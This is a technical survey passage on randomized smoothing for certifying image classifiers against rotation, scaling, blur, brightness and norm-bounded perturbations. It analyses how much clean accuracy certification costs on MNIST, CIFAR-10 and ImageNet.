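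A guarantee that covers contrast and brightness together needs a higher vote than a guarantee for either one alone, because changing the contrast alters the effect of the random brightness changes. Suppose an attacker reduces the contrast to 60%. A random brightness change added afterwards then has the same effect as a change 1/0.6 times as large added beforehand, so the random changes spread more widely than they did in the measured vote. A network with a 99% vote might be right only for brightness changes within 2.58 standard deviations, and just 87.8% of the more widely spread changes fall in that range. The proof has to start from 87.8% and then also cover the shift in the two parameters. Combined guarantees still need no pixel noise.

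### Rotation and scaling, step by step

Interpolation rules out this approach for rotation, so Li and colleagues check a finite set of angles and use pixel noise to cover the angles in between.

First, they choose N evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α_N that span the range, and rotate the image by each.

Second, they bound the interpolation error, which is the l2 distance between a rotated image and the nearest of the N sampled ones. The certificate requires an upper bound M on this distance that holds for every angle in the range. They place n finer angles between each pair of neighbouring sampled angles and compute the squared distance at each one. Between two adjacent finer angles, the squared distance can exceed the average of its values at those two angles by at most L times the gap between them. Here L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle.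 This gives an upper bound for each gap, and M is the square root of the largest one.

L depends only on the image. Each pixel contributes the product of twice its distance from the centre, the largest brightness difference between neighbouring pixels along its path, and the largest brightness on that path. L is highest for images with sharp, bright edges far from the centre. For scaling, the black border causes sudden jumps at certain scaling factors, at most one for each row and column, and the calculation treats the interval around each jump separately.

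Third, they add pixel noise of level σ to each of the N rotated images and take a vote. The classifier is certified for the whole range if every sampled angle gives the same correct label and satisfies

σΦ⁻¹(p_A) > M.

The certificate holds because an image rotated by any angle in the range equals one of the sampled images plus a perturbation no larger than M, which the ordinary l2 certificate at that sampled image covers. If the l2 certificate fails at even one sampled angle, the image is not certified for the range.

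The two levels of sampling greatly reduce computation. Li and colleagues give a CIFAR-10 example with N = 556 and n = 200. The finer angles require only image processing, so the network runs only on noisy copies of 556 images. With up to 10,000 copies each, that is at most 5.6 million runs, compared with more than a billion if every finer angle needed its own vote. In practice the number is much lower, because the procedure moves on as soon as an angle passes and stops at the first failure.

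The 0.1% error probability now has to cover all 556 votes, so each vote gets 1/556 of it. Even 10,000 identical answers then prove only that p_A is at least 99.87%. The largest provable radius at each angle is therefore about 3.0σ, so M can't exceed 0.15 at σ = 0.05 or 0.36 at σ = 0.12.

### How large a vote the noise requires

Li and colleagues use σ = 0.05 to certify rotation on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.12 to certify scaling. On the usual scale of 255 grey levels, these are standard deviations of about 13 and 31 levels. The required vote is Φ(M/σ), shown here for two illustrative values of M.

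| Interpolation error bound M | Vote required at σ = 0.05 | Vote required at σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 84% | 66% |
| 0.131 | 99.6% | 86% |

At M = 0.050 the weaker noise is probably the better choice, since an 84% vote is a modest requirement for a network that handles slight noise well. At M = 0.131, with the weaker noise, the network must classify almost every noisy copy correctly at every sampled angle. The stronger noise lowers the required vote to 86%, but it makes every noisy copy harder to classify, including copies of the unrotated image.

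A rotation certificate of this type therefore contains a norm-bounded certificate. Each sampled image has a certified l2 radius R greater than M, so every rotated image between samples has a certified radius of at least R − M. This includes the unaltered image, since zero degrees lies in the range. The guarantee covers a thin tube around the curve of rotated images, although certifying rotation alone requires covering only the curve.

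Certifying that tube lowers accuracy even on unaltered photographs. The classifier labels each photograph by a vote over noisy copies, so it loses whatever accuracy the network loses at that noise level. The size of this loss depends on σ, and the tube can be very thin. At σ = 0.05 its radius is at most 0.15, enough to change a single pixel by 38 grey levels.

Li and colleagues also make deliberate use of the tube. If the attacker may rotate the image, change its brightness by up to b₀ and then add any perturbation of l2 size up to r, the condition becomes

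σΦ⁻¹(p_A) > √((M + r)² + (σb₀/σ_b)²),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the random brightness changes. Take M = 0.050, σ = 0.05, b₀ = 0.2 and σ_b = 0.2. Adding brightness raises the required vote from 84% to 92%, and a perturbation of r = 0.05 raises it further to 98.7%. The network can meet these requirements without any increase in pixel noise if its votes are lopsided enough.

Fischer and colleagues arrive at a similar structure in a different way. They also randomize the angle, as one would for translation, and handle interpolation by making the inner classifier robust to it. The classifier must assign the same class to an image rotated twice and an image rotated once by the combined angle. If the l2 distance between the two images is at most E, an l2 certificate of radius E is enough, and they obtain it by adding pixel noise. The bound E may fail for a small share ρ of random angles,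 so they subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B. With p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, this reduces the certified angle by about 7%.

More computation can make M, and the noise needed to cover it, as small as one likes, but it can't do the same for E. M falls roughly in proportion to the spacing of the sampled angles, so doubling the number of angles roughly halves it. In the table's hardest case, halving M from 0.131 lowers the required vote at σ = 0.05 from 99.6% to about 90%. E can't fall below the real difference between rotating twice and rotating once. For example, the white dot moved by two half-pixel shifts ended up 0.61 away from the dot moved by one whole pixel, and no finer search would reduce that distance. In the method of Li and colleagues, who also measured the effect of using more angles, the clean-accuracy loss from pixel noise therefore comes partly from limited computation.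 In the nested method, the noise can't go below a minimum that depends on the image.

### Why larger images need more noise

Sampling more angles takes the most computation for large photographs, which also have the largest M. For example, a colour image might be black on the left and white on the right, with a sharp vertical edge through the centre. Sampling 556 evenly spaced angles from −10 to 10 degrees puts every angle in that range within 0.018 degrees of a sampled one. In each row, a rotation of 0.018 degrees moves the edge by a small fraction of a pixel and changes one pixel by that fraction. Squaring these changes, adding them up over all rows and three colours, and taking the square root gives an l2 distance of about 0.03 for a 32 by 32 image and about 0.5 for a 224 by 224 image.

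The larger image is seven times as wide, so it has seven times as many pixels along the edge, and each moves about seven times as far. The distance therefore grows by a factor of 7^1.5, or 18.5. With soft shading, it grows by a factor of only 7. Enlarging a smooth picture makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which cancels the greater movement, so each pixel changes as much as before, but there are 49 times as many pixels.

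At σ = 0.05, the small image with the edge needs a vote of about 70%, while the large one can't be certified. The large image needs σ of at least 0.17, and at σ = 0.5 it needs a vote of about 85%. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.5 for rotation on ImageNet, ten times the level they used on CIFAR-10. Reducing M to the small image's value instead of raising σ would take nearly twenty times as many angles. Even at σ = 0.5, certifying one ImageNet photograph for rotations of up to 30 degrees took 2,358 seconds on average, compared with 141 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

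A larger image can tolerate more noise per pixel, so the two noise levels aren't directly comparable. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224 by 224 photograph into a 32 by 32 one and divides the standard deviation of independent noise by 7, so σ = 0.5 becomes 0.07, close to the level on CIFAR-10. A network could do this averaging in its first layers. For smooth content, the extra tolerance fully offsets the larger M, since both grow sevenfold. For sharp edges, it offsets only part of the increase, because M grows 18.5 times, which leaves the larger image worse off by a factor of about 2.6.

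Averaging away strong noise also discards some of the detail that separates similar classes, such as the coat textures of the many dog breeds in ImageNet. That detail may not matter for telling a ship from a frog in CIFAR-10. The same noise level after averaging can therefore lower clean accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the formulas for the certificate can't predict by how much.

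## Measured cost of certification against norm-bounded perturbations

Pixel noise was originally used to certify classifiers against l2 perturbations, and the clearest measurements of how much clean accuracy is lost at a given noise level come from that setting.

### Clean accuracy at each noise level

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) on ImageNet. They added noise to the training images at the same level that the vote would later use. With ordinary training, these architectures reach about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet, which provides a rough baseline for estimating the loss.

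| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Approximate loss (points) | ImageNet, clean accuracy | Approximate loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 11 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 17 | 67% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28 | 57% | 19 |
| 1.0 | 47% | 47 | 44% | 32 |

At equal σ, clean accuracy falls less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet images are larger. Averaging an ImageNet photograph down to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, reduces noise of σ = 1.0 to about 0.14. ImageNet accuracy fell 32 points at this noise level, while CIFAR-10 accuracy fell 11 points at a similar level, σ = 0.12.

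Some of the loss comes from the voting procedure. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 noisy copies of each image gave the right answer for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right for 69% and abstained on 1%. The 67% in the table comes from the certification procedure, which requires the winning class to have more than half of all votes. Ordinary prediction requires only a clear lead over the runner-up, which may explain why its 69% is two points higher.

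### Training at a fixed noise level

The loss depends on the training method as well as the noise level. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) kept the certificate of Cohen and colleagues and changed only the training. For each training image, they searched for the perturbation of l2 size at most ε that most reduced the average probability of the right class over several noisy copies. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25. Its last three rows come from one set of runs that differ only in ε.

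| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% |
| Attacks up to ε = 0.25 | 81% | 67% | 52% | 40% |
| Attacks up to ε = 1.0 | 73% | 65% | 56% | 46% |
| Attacks up to ε = 2.0 | 61% | 56% | 51% | 45% |

Mild attacks improved every figure, including clean accuracy. The attacks may not explain all of the improvement, because Salman and colleagues also changed the number of passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. Compared with the mildest attacks, the strongest lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and raised certified accuracy only at radius 0.75, by 5 points. On ImageNet, the best classifier for radius 0.5 had 56% certified accuracy and 65% clean accuracy, compared with 49% and 67% for noise-only training.

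Extra data helped more. Salman and colleagues trained networks first on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 more images with labels guessed by an ordinary network. At radius 0.25, the best classifier had a clean accuracy of 91% and a certified accuracy of 81%. Its clean accuracy was about 3 points below the undefended 94%, but an undefended network would also gain from the extra data, so the true loss is probably larger. Clean accuracy improved only at small radii. At radius 2.0, the best classifier with both kinds of extra data had a clean accuracy of 41%, against 47% for noise-only training, though it certified 18% of images instead of 7%.

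Papers usually report the clean accuracy of whichever classifier has the highest certified accuracy at a given radius, which can exaggerate how much clean accuracy is lost to certification. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues with the highest certified accuracy uses σ = 0.5, with 43% certified and 66% clean accuracy. Their σ = 0.25 classifier has one point less certified accuracy (42%) but 11 points more clean accuracy (77%).

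An l2 certificate also covers a small l∞ ball, since changing each of d numbers by at most r gives an l2 perturbation of at most r√d. Salman and colleagues used this bound to compare smoothing with other certificates on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255, or two grey levels, in each number.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 86.2% | 68.2% |
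| Smoothing with unlabelled data (Carmon and colleagues) | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Interval bounds | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| Convex bounds, one network (Wong and Kolter) | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| Convex bounds, several networks (Wong and Kolter) | 64.1% | 63.6% |

In the last row, clean and certified accuracy differ by only half a point, but clean accuracy is about 30 points below that of a good undefended network.

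### Uneven noise

Newer smoothing methods can improve on the 2019 figures. Some put a denoising network in front of the classifier so that it receives cleaner images. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each pixel its own noise level, so the pixels that matter most for the class can receive weaker noise.

If pixel i gets noise σ_i times a common level, the certificate covers every perturbation δ for which the vector with entries δ_i/σ_i has norm at most R. This region is a stretched ball, and the largest ordinary ball inside it has radius R times the smallest σ_i. The pixel with the least noise therefore limits the guarantee against an attacker who can change any pixel. Choosing the noise separately for each pixel can still enlarge that ordinary ball if it makes the votes sufficiently more lopsided.

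Hong and colleagues report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is a relative gain, such as from 10% to about 28%. It could occur whether clean accuracy rises, falls or stays the same, so it is not evidence that the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk.

### Adversarially trained models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes a much larger comparison for empirical defences, which have withstood known attacks but carry no proof. It takes 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same four attacks, and compares their clean accuracy with published figures for undefended models, including ones of the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes.

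| Data set and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean empirical robust accuracy | Mean loss, matched architecture (points) | Mean loss, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
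| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The mean losses are much larger when measured against the best undefended model of any architecture, ranging from 7.7 points for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 to 29.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures also include the advantage of a stronger architecture, so the matched columns better measure the cost of robustness.

Even the matched comparisons may understate the accuracy loss. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the l∞ group used extra training data, which their undefended counterparts may not have had. Bunzel also had to compare some large networks with smaller ones from the same family, such as WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust models, with WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy. One robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds its matched baseline by 0.40 points, but the baselines are too approximate for this to be more than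 weak evidence that robustness can come without a loss of accuracy.

The mean clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year in the collection. Newer models also use better architectures, so a smaller accuracy loss from robustness doesn't explain the whole rise.

These losses can't be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost to certification. At an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models average 91.8% clean accuracy and 76.4% accuracy under attack. At the same radius, the best classifier of Salman and colleagues with both kinds of extra data had 81% clean and 63% certified accuracy. The l∞ limit of 8/255 corresponds to an l2 radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 their best classifier without extra data had 53% clean and 24% certified accuracy. The two groups of models differ in age and architecture,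 but proving that a network is robust is also harder than making it withstand known attacks.

Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training appears avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images so close to the boundary between classes that a tenth of the usual perturbation was enough to make a network misclassify them. Training with weaker perturbations on these images and full-strength ones on the rest hardly changed robustness but could improve clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images did reduce robustness.

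### Why l∞ certificates need so much noise

The factor √d is small for thumbnails but large for photographs. Covering l∞ changes of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image requires an l2 radius of 6.1. Even if 99% of the votes went to one class, σ would have to be 2.6, which is more than twice the full range of pixel values from black to white.

Two results limit how much another kind of noise could help against l∞ perturbations. Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved that for a broad class of distributions that treat the pixels independently, the largest provable l∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Blum and colleagues (2020) proved that if a noise distribution is to work with every base classifier, its variance on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to d for a fixed l∞ radius and a fixed lead in the vote.

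An example shows where √d comes from. Suppose each pixel gets independent noise with standard deviation s, and the base classifier looks only at the average of all d pixels. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of only s/√d, because independent errors largely cancel. An attacker who adds r to every pixel moves the average by the full r. If the classifier returns class A whenever the average is below a threshold that gives A a share p_A of the votes, the attacker can overturn the vote once r exceeds

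sΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d.

For large d this holds whatever the shape of the noise, since the average of many independent values is close to normally distributed. Normal noise can certify exactly this radius. A certificate based only on p_A must also hold for this classifier, so no other independent noise of the same strength can certify a larger radius.

Uniform noise over a cube, which has the same shape as the l∞ ball, gives a much smaller provable l∞ radius than Gaussian noise does. According to the formulas that Hong and colleagues list, the radius from uniform noise shrinks roughly as 1/d, where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, with equal noise on each pixel and 99% of the vote going to the top class, it is about 55 times smaller than the radius from Gaussian noise.

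These limits apply to certificates that use no information about the base classifier except its votes. They don't rule out a robust classifier, or a proof that uses the network's internal structure.

### Classes that lose their territory

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra and colleagues (2021) proved that smoothing with noise shrinks the region where a classifier predicts a given class if that region is bounded or narrow. As a result, some classes lose more accuracy than others.

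Suppose a classifier returns class A only if all of k measurements are positive, and otherwise returns B. Smoothing adds independent noise of level σ to each measurement. If every measurement of an input equals a, the smoothed classifier returns A only when the share of votes for A, Φ(a/σ)^k, exceeds one half. This requires a to be more than 0.54σ for k = 2, 1.5σ for k = 10 and 2.5σ for k = 100. Inputs closer to the boundary switch from A to B, although the base classifier labels them correctly without noise.

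Mohapatra and colleagues also argue that training on noisy images doesn't necessarily solve this, because such training and the vote have different objectives. In a simple example, each image is a single number. Class A is always 0, class B is equally often −1 or 1, and all three values are equally common. With σ = 0.7, the base classifier that is most accurate on noisy inputs returns A for inputs between about −0.42 and 0.42. Only 45% of the noisy copies of 0 fall in that range, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies every image in class A. Widening the range to ±0.5 makes the base classifier slightly less accurate on noisy inputs but gives A 52% of the vote at 0. B still gets 78% of the vote at −1 and 1, so the smoothed classifier classifies every image correctly.

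### With one or two random parameters

The dimension limit is not a problem for parameter smoothing because d is the number of random parameters in that case. Covering every combination of horizontal and vertical shifts of up to r pixels each requires a radius of r√2, whether the image has 784 values or 150,528.

Shrinking regions can still lower clean accuracy. Suppose a network recognises an object only within 35 pixels of its usual position. With independent horizontal and vertical shifts at σ = 30, half of all copies move farther than that. If the network gives those copies the same wrong label, that label wins the vote even for the unaltered photograph. Objects that a network recognises only in a narrow range of positions would be misclassified first.

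Better training can remove this loss without causing errors on another class, unless shifted images of different classes coincide. Pixel noise at σ = 0.25, however, moves copies of a CIFAR-10 image an l2 distance of about 14 in random directions, and the noisy copies of different classes may overlap so much that no network can tell them apart.

Rotation and scaling certificates that use pixel noise rely on l2 guarantees, so the l∞ limit doesn't apply to them directly, but they must cover an interpolation error that grows with image size. The l2 results of Cohen and colleagues suggest how much clean accuracy this noise removes. Li and colleagues use σ = 0.12 for scaling on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 for rotation on ImageNet. At those noise levels, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers lost about 11 points on CIFAR-10 and about 19 on ImageNet. For rotation on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues use σ = 0.05,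 which is lower than any level Cohen and colleagues tested, so the loss should be smaller than 11 points if the training is comparable.

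## Clean accuracy of smoothed classifiers on three datasets

Judging by the networks trained on pixel noise alone, certifying against rotation should lower clean accuracy by less than 11 points on CIFAR-10 and about 19 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues measured the losses for their own classifiers in the full version of *TSS* (2021). With certification against rotations of up to 30 degrees, clean accuracy fell by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 28.2 on ImageNet, and rose slightly on MNIST. With certification against translation or brightness changes, it fell by at most 2.2 points on any of the three datasets.

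### How the networks learned

Li and colleagues evaluated every classifier on 500 test images per dataset. Each certified network had an undefended counterpart of the same architecture: a small convolutional network for MNIST, a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The undefended networks classified 98.6%, 88.6% and 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly.

The certified networks were trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. For translation, brightness and blur, the alterations usually followed the same distribution as those in the later vote. Rotation training combined a random rotation, pixel noise at the level the certificate uses, and a random brightness change. The angles went slightly beyond the certified range, up to 35 degrees for a guarantee of 30. Scaling training worked the same way, with factors between 0.65 and 1.35 for a guarantee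 of ±30%. Training included brightness changes because the same networks were also used for guarantees that cover rotation or scaling together with brightness.

Training also included consistency regularization, a penalty for giving different answers on altered copies of the same image. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, introduced it for pixel noise. The network outputs a probability for each class on each copy. If m is the average of these outputs over the copies and p is the output on one copy, the penalty for that copy is

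−Σ m_k log p_k,

summed over the classes k. Suppose there are two classes and two copies, and the network gives the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average penalty is 0.73. It falls to 0.61 if both copies get 0.7, and to 0.06 if both get 0.99. It is also 0.06 if both get 0.01, because the penalty ignores the true label. Only the ordinary training loss, added to the penalty, rewards being right.

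The penalty can lower clean accuracy if its weight is too large. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin found that a weight of 10 raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 from 42.8% to 50.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 64.8%. At a weight of 20, clean accuracy was 59.0%. On MNIST, a weight of 40 often produced classifiers that had the largest provable radius for every image but were no more accurate than guessing. Li and colleagues used a weight of 10 throughout.

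Li and colleagues trained the MNIST networks from scratch for 100 passes through the training images, and the CIFAR-10 networks for 150. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned existing networks for two passes. The translation, brightness and blur networks started from an ordinary ResNet-50. The rotation and scaling networks started from a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had already trained to withstand pixel noise. Li and colleagues did not tune the training settings and expected better training to improve their results.

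### Losses by transformation

The table gives clean accuracy, with the loss in percentage points in brackets. A negative loss means accuracy rose. Where the certified range differs between datasets, the table lists the ranges in the order MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet.

| Guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 98.6% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Brightness, ±50% / 40% / 40% | 98.2% (0.4) | 87.8% (0.8) | 72.2% (2.2) |
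| Brightness and contrast, same ranges | 98.0% (0.6) | 86.8% (1.8) | 72.2% (2.2) |
| Translation, 8 / 20 / 100 pixels | 99.6% (−1.0) | 87.0% (1.6) | 73.0% (1.4) |
| Blur, squared radius 36 / 16 / 36 | 96.8% (1.8) | 76.2% (12.4) | 59.2% (15.2) |
| Brightness, contrast, translation and blur together, smaller ranges | 98.2% (0.4) | 77.6% (11.0) | 61.6% (12.8) |
| Rotation, ±50° / 30° / 30° | 99.4% (−0.8) | 82.6% (6.0) | 46.2% (28.2) |
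| Scaling, ±30% | 99.4% (−0.8) | 79.8% (8.8) | 50.8% (23.6) |

The gains on MNIST are too small to count as evidence that certification helps clean accuracy. The undefended network got seven of the 500 images wrong, and the rotation and scaling networks each got three wrong, so the gain of 0.8 points is a difference of four images. Even if a certified network corrected four errors and made no new ones, a four-to-zero split in either direction would arise by chance one time in eight. If the gain is real, it probably comes from training on altered copies of the images, which the undefended network was not trained on.

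The brightness and translation losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are also within the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points for an accuracy near 88% and 2 points for one near 74%. Every measured difference is a loss, so a true loss of a point or two is plausible. But this agreement is weaker evidence because the models share test images, and small differences between these models are erratic. On ImageNet, translation networks with random shifts of σ = 20, 30 and 40 pixels had clean accuracies of 70.0%, 72.6% and 70.0%. Jeong and Shin got slightly different accuracies from the published ones for another smoothing method, and traced the difference to the original evaluation's use of 500 test images.

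Sampling error can't explain the rotation and scaling losses on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the losses are 2.7 and 3.8 times the standard error of the difference, respectively, even when that error is calculated as if the two networks had been tested on different images. On ImageNet, both losses are at least about eight times the standard error.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is a bigger problem because the undefended 110-layer residual network reached only 88.6%, while this architecture normally reaches about 94%. The same architecture did slightly better, at 89.0%, when trained on shifts with σ = 10 pixels. Measured against 94%, the loss would be about 11 points for rotation, 14 for scaling and 6 for brightness. Those figures would be too high if the training recipe that weakened the baseline also held back the certified networks. The paper describes the recipe for the certified networks but not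 for the undefended ones, so the true loss could lie anywhere between the loss measured against 88.6% and the loss measured against 94%.

### Blur is resolvable and still costly

In Li and colleagues' experiments, certifying against Gaussian blur, a resolvable transformation, lowered clean accuracy by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.2 on ImageNet. Both drops were larger than those for rotation or scaling on CIFAR-10. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that there is no apparent loss of clean accuracy for resolvable transformations.

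Smoothing against resolvable transformations, such as blur, needs no pixel noise, but the randomly transformed copies of an image can still be hard to recognise. For blur, the smoothed classifier labels even a sharp photograph by a vote over blurred copies. On ImageNet, the mean squared blur radius is 10, so only about 10% of the copies have a blur radius below one pixel.

Clean accuracy fell steadily as the random blur got stronger:

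| Mean squared radius of the random blur | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.0% | 76.2% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 57.4% | 53.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest blur also had the highest certified accuracy, at 63.6%, compared with 60.6% and 53.0% for the stronger ones, so an even weaker blur might have reduced the loss of clean accuracy further. With a mean of 4, the guarantee would require 99.1% of the vote instead of 98.0%, which a well-trained network might reach. There was less scope for this on ImageNet, where a mean of 5 already lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and was too weak to certify any photograph at the chosen radius.

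Blur also seems to account for most of the clean accuracy lost when the guarantee covers four transformations at once. On ImageNet, that classifier used random blur with a mean of 5 and reached 61.6%, only 1.8 points below the classifier that used the same blur alone. On CIFAR-10, the mean was just 1, but clean accuracy was still only 77.6%, compared with 89.0% for comparable random shifts alone and 87.8% for comparable brightness and contrast changes. Either a blur about one pixel wide is enough to lower accuracy on a 32-pixel image, or the transformations are harder to handle together than separately. The results don't show which, because Li and colleagues did not train a network on the mild blur alone.

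Clean accuracy generally falls only slightly when the random copies remain easy to recognise. This fits the small losses for translation and brightness and the larger loss for blur. It also fits rotation and scaling, where pixel noise makes the copies hard to recognise.

### Changing the noise level

Li and colleagues retrained and recertified the rotation and scaling classifiers at three noise levels per dataset. The guarantees are the same as before.

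| Data set | σ | Rotation, clean | Rotation, certified | Scaling, clean | Scaling, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 99.2% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| MNIST | 0.12 | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 99.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 82.0% | 63.6% | 85.4% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 78.6% | 62.0% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 72.2% | 59.0% | 79.2% | 58.8% |
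| ImageNet | 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

(Two CIFAR-10 figures are 0.6 points lower than in the main results, a difference of three images.)

On MNIST, the noise level makes no noticeable difference to clean accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, or 51 grey levels, doesn't hide a white digit on a black background.

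On CIFAR-10, much of the published loss for scaling was avoidable. The main results use σ = 0.12 and show a loss of 8.8 points. At σ = 0.05, the loss was 3.2 points, with clean accuracy at 85.4%, and certified accuracy was no lower. Li and colleagues say they did not tune the noise levels and that some may not be the best choices. For rotation, they had already picked the weakest noise they tried, which gave the best clean and certified accuracy. They tested no σ below 0.05, so the remaining losses of about 6 points for rotation and 3 for scaling are not necessarily the minimum.

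On ImageNet, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise clean accuracy for rotation by 9.4 points but lose two-thirds of the certificates, because the provable radius would no longer cover the interpolation error of most photographs. Raising σ to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy to 32.2%, and certified accuracy also falls because it can't exceed clean accuracy. Even the weakest noise, which certified fewer than one photograph in ten, lowered clean accuracy by 18.8 points for rotation and 15.6 for scaling.

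### A finer search allows weaker noise

The noise only has to cover M, the bound on the interpolation error. Li and colleagues tested how much a tighter bound helps on CIFAR-10 when certifying against rotations of up to 10 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. They varied N, the number of sampled angles, and n, the number of finer angles between each adjacent pair. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

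| N | n | Average M | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 12.6% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The clean accuracies at the three noise levels were 83.0%, 79.2% and 79.6%. These accuracies don't depend on N or n, which affect only the proof.

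With 556 angles and n = 200, σ = 0.12 gives the highest certified accuracy, 60.4%, with 79.6% clean accuracy. With n = 2,000, σ = 0.05 gives the highest certified accuracy, 70.2%, with 83.0% clean accuracy. The finer search therefore raised certified accuracy by about 10 points and clean accuracy by about 3, with no change to the training method.

The fine search did not take more time overall. Computing M took 22.5 seconds per image instead of 2.0, but the votes at σ = 0.05 took 62 seconds instead of 490, because sampling at an angle stops once the vote is clearly sufficient. The coarse search with σ = 0.12 took about as long in total as the fine search with σ = 0.05.

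The two searches with 556 angles rotate the image by the same angles, so they have the same true interpolation error, and the difference between 0.131 and 0.050 is slack in the bound. The squared bound is the measured squared distance plus a safety term proportional to 1/n. Solving for the two unknowns from the two averages gives a true error of about 0.03. The same calculation for 56 angles gives about 0.30, as expected for angles ten times as far apart. These figures are rough because they come from averages over images, but they suggest that an even finer search could reduce the noise from 0.05 to about 0.03 on CIFAR-10 while requiring a similar vote.

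On MNIST, Li and colleagues ran the same test for scaling by up to 50% combined with brightness changes of up to 50%. A coarser search, with 2,500 scaling factors, loosened the bound and cut certified accuracy at σ = 0.05 from 97.2% to 18.8%. Raising σ to 0.09 restored it to 97.0%. Clean accuracy stayed between 99.4% and 99.6% at every noise level, so the extra noise made up for the looser bound with little loss of clean accuracy.

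They did not repeat the test on ImageNet, where the result would matter most. If a tighter bound made σ = 0.25 sufficient there, the clean-accuracy losses would fall to 18.8 points for rotation and 15.6 for scaling. Certification is already slow on ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 timings show that tightening the bound can save more time than it takes.

### How much of the ImageNet loss comes from noise

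A network trained on noise alone gives some idea of how much of the lost accuracy comes from the noise and how much from the consistency penalty. The clean ImageNet accuracies below come from Salman and colleagues for noise-only training and from Jeong and Shin for training with the penalty. Jeong and Shin also used ResNet-50 and a weight of 10.

| σ | Noise only | Noise and consistency penalty | Noise and scaling | Noise and rotation |
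|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 54% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 41% | 33.8% | 32.2% |

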